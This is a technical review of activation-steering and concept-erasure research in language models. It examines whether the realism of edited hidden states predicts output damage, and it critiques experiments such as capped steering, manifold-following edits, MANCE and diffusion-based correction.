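Some geometric measures, such as the separation measures in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, predict whether steering will work but not whether it will do damage. A researcher could use such a measure to choose a behaviour or a layer, but it describes two groups of natural states, not the edited state.

Separation is also not enough to choose a layer for steering. Herbster and colleagues measured it in Llama with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For honesty, separation was greatest around layer 32 and then levelled off, but steering worked best at layer 26. For compassion, the two groups hardly overlapped from the early layers onwards, but steering worked best at layer 29. For both behaviours, the groups were still well separated in the last layers, but steering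 there worked poorly.

*Why Steering Works* implies that a steering vector's alignment with the concept's direction can predict whether steering succeeds without predicting the damage it does. In the paper's formula for preference, the effect of steering depends on this alignment multiplied by validity. The formula for utility omits alignment because the paper assumes that a vector for a concept has almost no component along the direction associated with utility.

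### How close these results come to a valid test

The table compares the experiments on four requirements for testing a realism score.

| Evidence | Score for each edited state | Edits of equal strength | Tested on new edits or data | Outcome separates damage from the intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Mover's Distance in a synthetic network | No, one value per set of edits | No | Accuracy on new classes, but no test of the regression on new transformations | No |
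| Predictions from feature statistics | No, one value per feature | Equal length in three of four models | Yes, new features and new passages | Partly |
| Displacement in Llama-3.3-70B | No, averages per setting | No, strength varies by design | No | No |
| Validity curve | No, inferred from strength | No, strength varies by design | No | Partly |

The study by Liu and Chen is closer to a direct test of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, because they scored individual edits. But they tested whether the scores could detect edits that relied on a pathway they had planted in the model, and the scores often did no better than chance. A score that fails to detect a hidden pathway might still predict KL divergence or a loss of accuracy.

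Grant and colleagues also applied several realism scores, including nearest-neighbour distance, local PCA distance and kernel density, to edits in real language models. They used these scores to show that edited states diverge from natural ones, but did not relate the scores to changes in the models' output.

Their appendix describes a procedure that could supply the missing data. It projects an edited state onto a flat patch through nearby natural states of the intended class, and subtracts the projection from the edited state to get a vector v. It then adds v to many other natural states and records the largest change in the output. If that change is below a chosen tolerance, the procedure labels v harmless. A researcher who also recorded the length of v would have a distance and an outcome for every edit.

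Duan's experiment would be another good starting point, since it has 300 directions per model, edits of equal length in three models, and a KL divergence for each edit. A researcher would have to score the edited states and use stronger edits, because the KL divergences at an edit strength of 1 were so small. The 2,048 passages would provide enough final-token states to invert the covariance matrix for GPT-2 (768 dimensions), but not for Llama (4,096). With 300 independent edits, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16 between a realism score and KL after controlling for other predictors.

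## Experiments that make edits more realistic and measure the result

Even if distance correlates strongly with damage, reducing the distance might not reduce the damage. Several groups have tested this more directly by forcing edits to stay closer to natural states and measuring what changed.

Their results are hard to interpret because a constraint often weakens the edit. Suppose a steering vector gives concept scores of 20, 40 and 60 at three strengths, with fluency scores of 90, 70 and 40. If adding a constraint at the middle strength changes the concept score to 20 and the fluency score to 90, using the lowest strength without the constraint would have done the same. If the constrained edit scores 40 for the concept and 80 for fluency, a lower strength can't explain the gain. A fair comparison therefore compares the methods at the same intended effect, or varies the strength of both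 and compares the resulting curves.

### Limiting how far an edit goes

Vogels and colleagues compared In-Distribution Steering, their method of using Mahalanobis distance to cap edit strength, with three other methods that add the same kind of steering vector. Two use a fixed strength, 1 or 1.5. The third, MERA, adds just enough of the vector to bring each state up to a set value along it, and doesn't change states that have already reached that value.

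The main test for text quality covered six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three behaviours: hallucination, preference for short-term rewards, and refusal. Steering success is the rise in the share of answers with the wanted behaviour, divided by the largest possible rise. These are the averages over all models and behaviours:

| Method | Steering success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
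| Fixed strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

On average, the capped method was much more successful than the fixed strengths, at slightly higher perplexity. But these averages compare edits with unequal effects. In four of the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the capped method and a fixed strength had success rates within 0.01 of each other. The fixed strength had lower perplexity in three of the four, all involving refusal. On the larger Qwen model, for example, the capped method had a success rate of 0.99 and a perplexity of 4.39, compared with 0.98 and 3.54 for a fixed strength of 1. On the smallest Llama model, a fixed strength of 1 did better on both measures.

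These cases don't show that a fixed strength is generally better. With only two fixed strengths, most combinations have no pair of edits with equal success, and testing more strengths might have favoured either method.

On the smaller Gemma model, the only one for which Vogels and colleagues report average strengths, the capped edits were stronger than the fixed-strength ones. Their average over layers and tokens was 0.12 to 0.33, compared with 0.08 for a fixed strength of 1, so the cap did not simply weaken the edits. But for refusal, MERA's average strength was more than twice that of the capped method (0.28 compared with 0.12), and its text collapsed, with a perplexity of 18.1 compared with 7.9. For short-term rewards, the capped method was stronger than MERA and had slightly higher perplexity. Vogels and colleagues attribute MERA's collapse to its larger strengths, so a lower setting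 might have prevented it without any realism score.

For a given state and steering vector, the strength determines the Mahalanobis distance, so this method can't separate their effects. It changes how much strength each token and layer receives. A researcher could isolate the effect of this allocation by shuffling the chosen strengths among tokens in the same layer. The average strength would stay the same, but each token's strength would no longer depend on distance. Vogels and colleagues varied the distance limit and found that looser limits made steering slightly more successful, but they reported only success for this test, not perplexity.

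### Keeping the natural length

A researcher can also require the edited state to have the same length as the original, so that steering only rotates it. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* separates the rotation from the change in length, and reports that keeping the natural length exactly could raise perplexity sharply, while a modest increase in length preserved fluency better.

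One possible reason is that rotating a state can change its direction more than adding a vector does. Suppose a state has length 1 and no component along the concept direction, and steering has to raise that component to 0.8. Adding a vector leaves the rest of the state unchanged and increases the length to 1.28. Rotating the state keeps the length at 1 but shrinks the rest of the state to 0.6 of its original size. The rotation turns the state by 53 degrees, compared with 39 degrees for the addition. Most language models rescale a state before each layer uses it, so the larger change in direction may matter more than the change in length. Rotation alone also cannot raise the component above 1.

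An edited state with a natural length can therefore have lost more of its other information than a longer one. A score based only on length would wrongly rank the first edit above the second.

### Following a curve through natural states

When a concept has a simple order, its natural states can lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tests whether edits should follow that curve, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. The researchers averaged the layer-28 states of Llama 3.1 8B for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's natural output probabilities.

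They then moved from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line, and inserted each state into 16 prompts. Both paths had the same start and end. At each step, the team measured how far the output was from the nearest point on the curve of natural outputs, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

distance between p and q = −log(sum over all answers of √(p × q))

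The table gives the totals along each path.

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, probability moved from each answer to the next in order. Along the straight path, it jumped between answers that weren't neighbours. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

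Shorter edits are unlikely to explain this gain. Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a path connects two days that are three steps apart. The midpoint of the straight path is 0.22 from the centre, while the midpoint of the curved path is on the circle. If the prompt's original state is equally likely to be any of the seven days, the more natural edit, to the curved midpoint, is longer, with a root-mean-square length of 1.41 compared with 1.02 for the edit to the straight midpoint.

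As in the earlier circle example, the midpoint of the straight path is closer to the average state, so Mahalanobis distance would wrongly rate that path as more realistic than the curved one. Methods based on that distance and methods based on a curve can therefore lead to opposite edits.

The comparison holds the intended effect equal only at the ends of the paths, because the two methods produce different answers in between. At the ends, the inserted states are identical, so the curve has no advantage. Someone who wants the model to answer "Thursday" instead of "Monday" can insert the average Thursday state without following either path. The measure also counts any unusual output as a fault, even one a researcher might want, such as an even split between Monday and Thursday.

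A second experiment came closer to measuring side effects. The prompt contained a sequence of words from a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, and the model had to predict a neighbouring word. The team fitted a surface to the model's states for the 25 grid positions. Moving along one axis of this surface changed the predicted position in that direction and had little effect on it in the other direction. Straight-line steering again made the prediction jump between positions.

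The team also ran the test in reverse, searching for states that would produce a given sequence of natural outputs and then checking whether those states lay near the original curve. For weekdays, the match had an R-squared of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24. A state can therefore lie some distance from the curve and still give a natural output.

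All the language experiments measured only the next token. The researchers leave behaviours such as refusal and persuasion, which have no obvious curve to follow, to future work.

### Erasing a concept along local directions

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied a similar idea to concept erasure, which removes information about one concept from a hidden state while keeping the rest. They hypothesized that, among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that stay on the surface of natural states should preserve other concepts better. This hypothesis allows a fair test because it compares edits that are equally effective on the target.

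Their method repeats three steps up to 60 times:

1. A small neural network learns to predict the concept from the hidden states, and its gradient shows which change would affect that prediction most.
2. Around each edited state, the method finds the nearest natural states and the main directions in which they vary. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along these directions, with more weight on those with more variation.
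3. It moves the state by at most 10% of the average distance to those neighbours.

The full version, MANCE++, first removes differences in the classes' averages and in how the classes vary. The tests covered 119 settings. Of these, 39 paired each of 13 language models with each of three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). The other 80 used 40 attributes of face photographs, each tested once with closely related attributes as controls and once with nearly unrelated ones.

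Avitan and colleagues measured leakage, which is how much better a newly trained probe predicts the erased concept than always guessing the most common class. They also measured how much accuracy a probe lost on control concepts, such as profession when they erased gender. They then compared the lowest leakage each method reached without losing more than a set amount of control accuracy. Testing the hypothesis would require matching methods by leakage, which they did not do.

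This reversal can be legitimate. If removing more information always lowers control accuracy further, a method that removes more for the same loss of accuracy also loses less accuracy for the same amount removed. But this holds only if both methods can reach the same level of removal, and the unconstrained version usually couldn't. The table gives results for the language models in percentage points, with the number of settings that stayed within the limit in brackets.

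| Allowed loss of control accuracy | Leakage, MANCE++ | Leakage, unconstrained version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 (33 of 39) | 5.7 (20 of 39) |
| 3 | 0.0 (37 of 39) | 9.8 (30 of 39) |
| 5 | 0.0 (38 of 39) | 10.0 (32 of 39) |
| 10 | 0.0 (39 of 39) | 9.8 (33 of 39) |

In seven language settings, the unconstrained version reduced leakage to chance while losing at most 1 point of control accuracy. MANCE++ came within 0.7 points of chance in all seven, with the same limit on lost accuracy. The intended effect was about equal in these settings, and the constraint had no clear advantage.

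The larger differences in the table may come from step size. In MANCE++, each step subtracts a multiple λ of the state's component along the chosen direction, and λ varies to keep the distance within the cap. The unconstrained version removes the cap and uses the average λ from MANCE++, 29.31, for every state, but this does not make the average distance the same.

Suppose the capped method lets two states each move by 5, and their components along the chosen direction are 0.1 and 5. The method uses λ = 50 for the first and λ = 1 for the second, an average of 25.5. Using λ = 25.5 for both, with the same update rule, moves the first state by 2.55 and the second by 127.5. The average distance rises from 5 to about 65.

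One result suggests that the unconstrained version's steps were not well chosen. Both versions start from the same preprocessing, which on its own reduced leakage to 0 for sycophancy in Mistral-7B. After the unconstrained steps, leakage was about 37 points. Across all language settings, the unconstrained version had more leakage than the preprocessing alone at every limit from 3 points upwards. With well-chosen steps, an unconstrained method could stop before making the result worse than its starting point.

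The comparison on photographs is cleaner at the loosest limit, where both methods kept all 40 attributes within 10 points. Leakage was 0.0 for MANCE++ and 0.4 for the unconstrained version with nearly unrelated controls, and 1.7 and 4.7 with closely related ones. The constraint may therefore help most when the concepts overlap, but the step sizes differ here too. Researchers would have to give the unconstrained gradient the same 10% cap on distance to find out whether direction matters.

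Avitan and colleagues also added their method to existing erasers. It reduced the average leakage of one linear eraser from 19.1 to 1.5 points, with at most 1 point of control accuracy lost. This doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint either, because the linear eraser leaves nonlinear information behind and any effective nonlinear method should remove some of it. All of these results are probe accuracies on the edited states. The team did not run the rest of the model on those states, so the effect on its output is unknown.

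### Restoring natural details after steering

Luo and colleagues make a steered state more natural after the edit instead of limiting the edit beforehand. They mix the steered state with an equal share of random noise, then use their diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides the finer details of the state, and the model replaces them with details typical of natural states, while the steered concept is ideally large enough to survive.

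The experiments tested the correction on 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, three personality traits, and positive or negative sentiment. Each one varied the edit strength and plotted concept expression against fluency, usually with a language model as the judge. The correction gave higher concept scores at the same fluency.

This design addresses the main objection to the other methods, which is that the correction might only shorten the steering vector. If it had, the results would have moved along the original curve, which already included lower strengths, but they moved to a better curve. For an "evil" personality trait, the original edit at strength 2 and the corrected edit at strength 3 were equally fluent, and in the examples the corrected text expressed the trait more clearly.

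However, that fluency score was only 34 out of 100. The correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average hidden state, and ordinary steering already damages the text at that strength. The results therefore support correcting very strong edits more than correcting mild ones.

Mixing in noise and removing it could also help for reasons unrelated to the learned distribution, such as by smoothing extreme values. A useful control would be to move each steered state the same distance towards the average natural state instead. Luo and colleagues did vary the quality of the diffusion model, and the models trained with more compute fit natural states better and also gave better sentiment steering, on both concept expression and fluency. The correction procedure was the same for all of them, so smoothing alone is a less likely explanation.

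Luo and colleagues also tested the procedure without steering, where any change in the output is damage. Replacing Llama 8B's natural states with the diffusion model's versions raised the loss by 0.051, which is about a 5% increase in perplexity. Replacing them with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions raised it by 0.198, or about 22% in perplexity. They suggest that the reconstructions lie further off-manifold. But they did not match the two methods by distance from the original state, so the diffusion model's versions may just have been closer to it.

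### Aiming at a natural counterpart

Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss, which penalizes the distance between edited states and the natural states they are supposed to imitate during training. On their synthetic data, the penalty reduced the Earth Mover's Distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still produced the intended class about as often as without it.

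The fall in distance is expected because the training penalises distance. Accuracy held up, so most of the original divergence was unnecessary for the intended effect. But accuracy measures only whether the edit worked, so this result doesn't show that removing the divergence prevented damage.

An edit that targets a natural counterpart is not necessarily smaller. In the hand-built circuit, the edit that activates a hidden pathway moves state B1 by 0.866. Replacing B1 with a natural class-A state gives the same prediction without activating that pathway, but moves B1 by 1. Choosing the shorter edit would therefore mean choosing the misleading one.

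Experiments on function vectors show a limit of this approach. A function vector makes a language model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without examples in the prompt. Patching in the model's own activation for the target task at one layer had almost no effect, but a much larger vector, unlike any natural activation, changed the answer. The patches that Makelov and colleagues tested in one layer of GPT-2 Small showed a similar contrast.

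One possible explanation is that other token positions and later layers still carry information about the original task, and a single natural state may be too weak to outweigh them. A larger vector can outweigh them, perhaps by pushing the state off an activation plateau. The natural edit then has a perfect realism score but no effect on the answer. This does not show that the unnatural vector is harmless, because the two edits can't be compared at equal intended effect when one of them fails to change the answer.

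### Length, direction, surface or class

Natural length has the least support as a goal. Strictly preserving it can harm fluency, and the longer edit is better in some cases for both the weekday curve and the hand-built circuit. Limiting an edit's strength can still prevent collapse, but the limit doesn't have to come from a realism score.

There is better evidence for staying near a local surface, at least for concepts with a simple order. Edits along the curve gave more natural outputs even though they were probably longer and further from the average state. Following the surface may help because later layers handle the change in an orderly way, even though the change is no smaller. It is still unclear whether direction has a separate benefit, because the erasure experiments changed direction and distance together.

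Class membership also matters because the diffusion model learned from natural states of every kind, so its correction could produce a typical state that no longer expresses the wanted concept. Luo and colleagues catch this by scoring the concept as well as fluency. A reference set for the intended class addresses the problem more directly, but the function-vector result suggests that one state of the right class may not be enough when the surrounding states still belong to another class.
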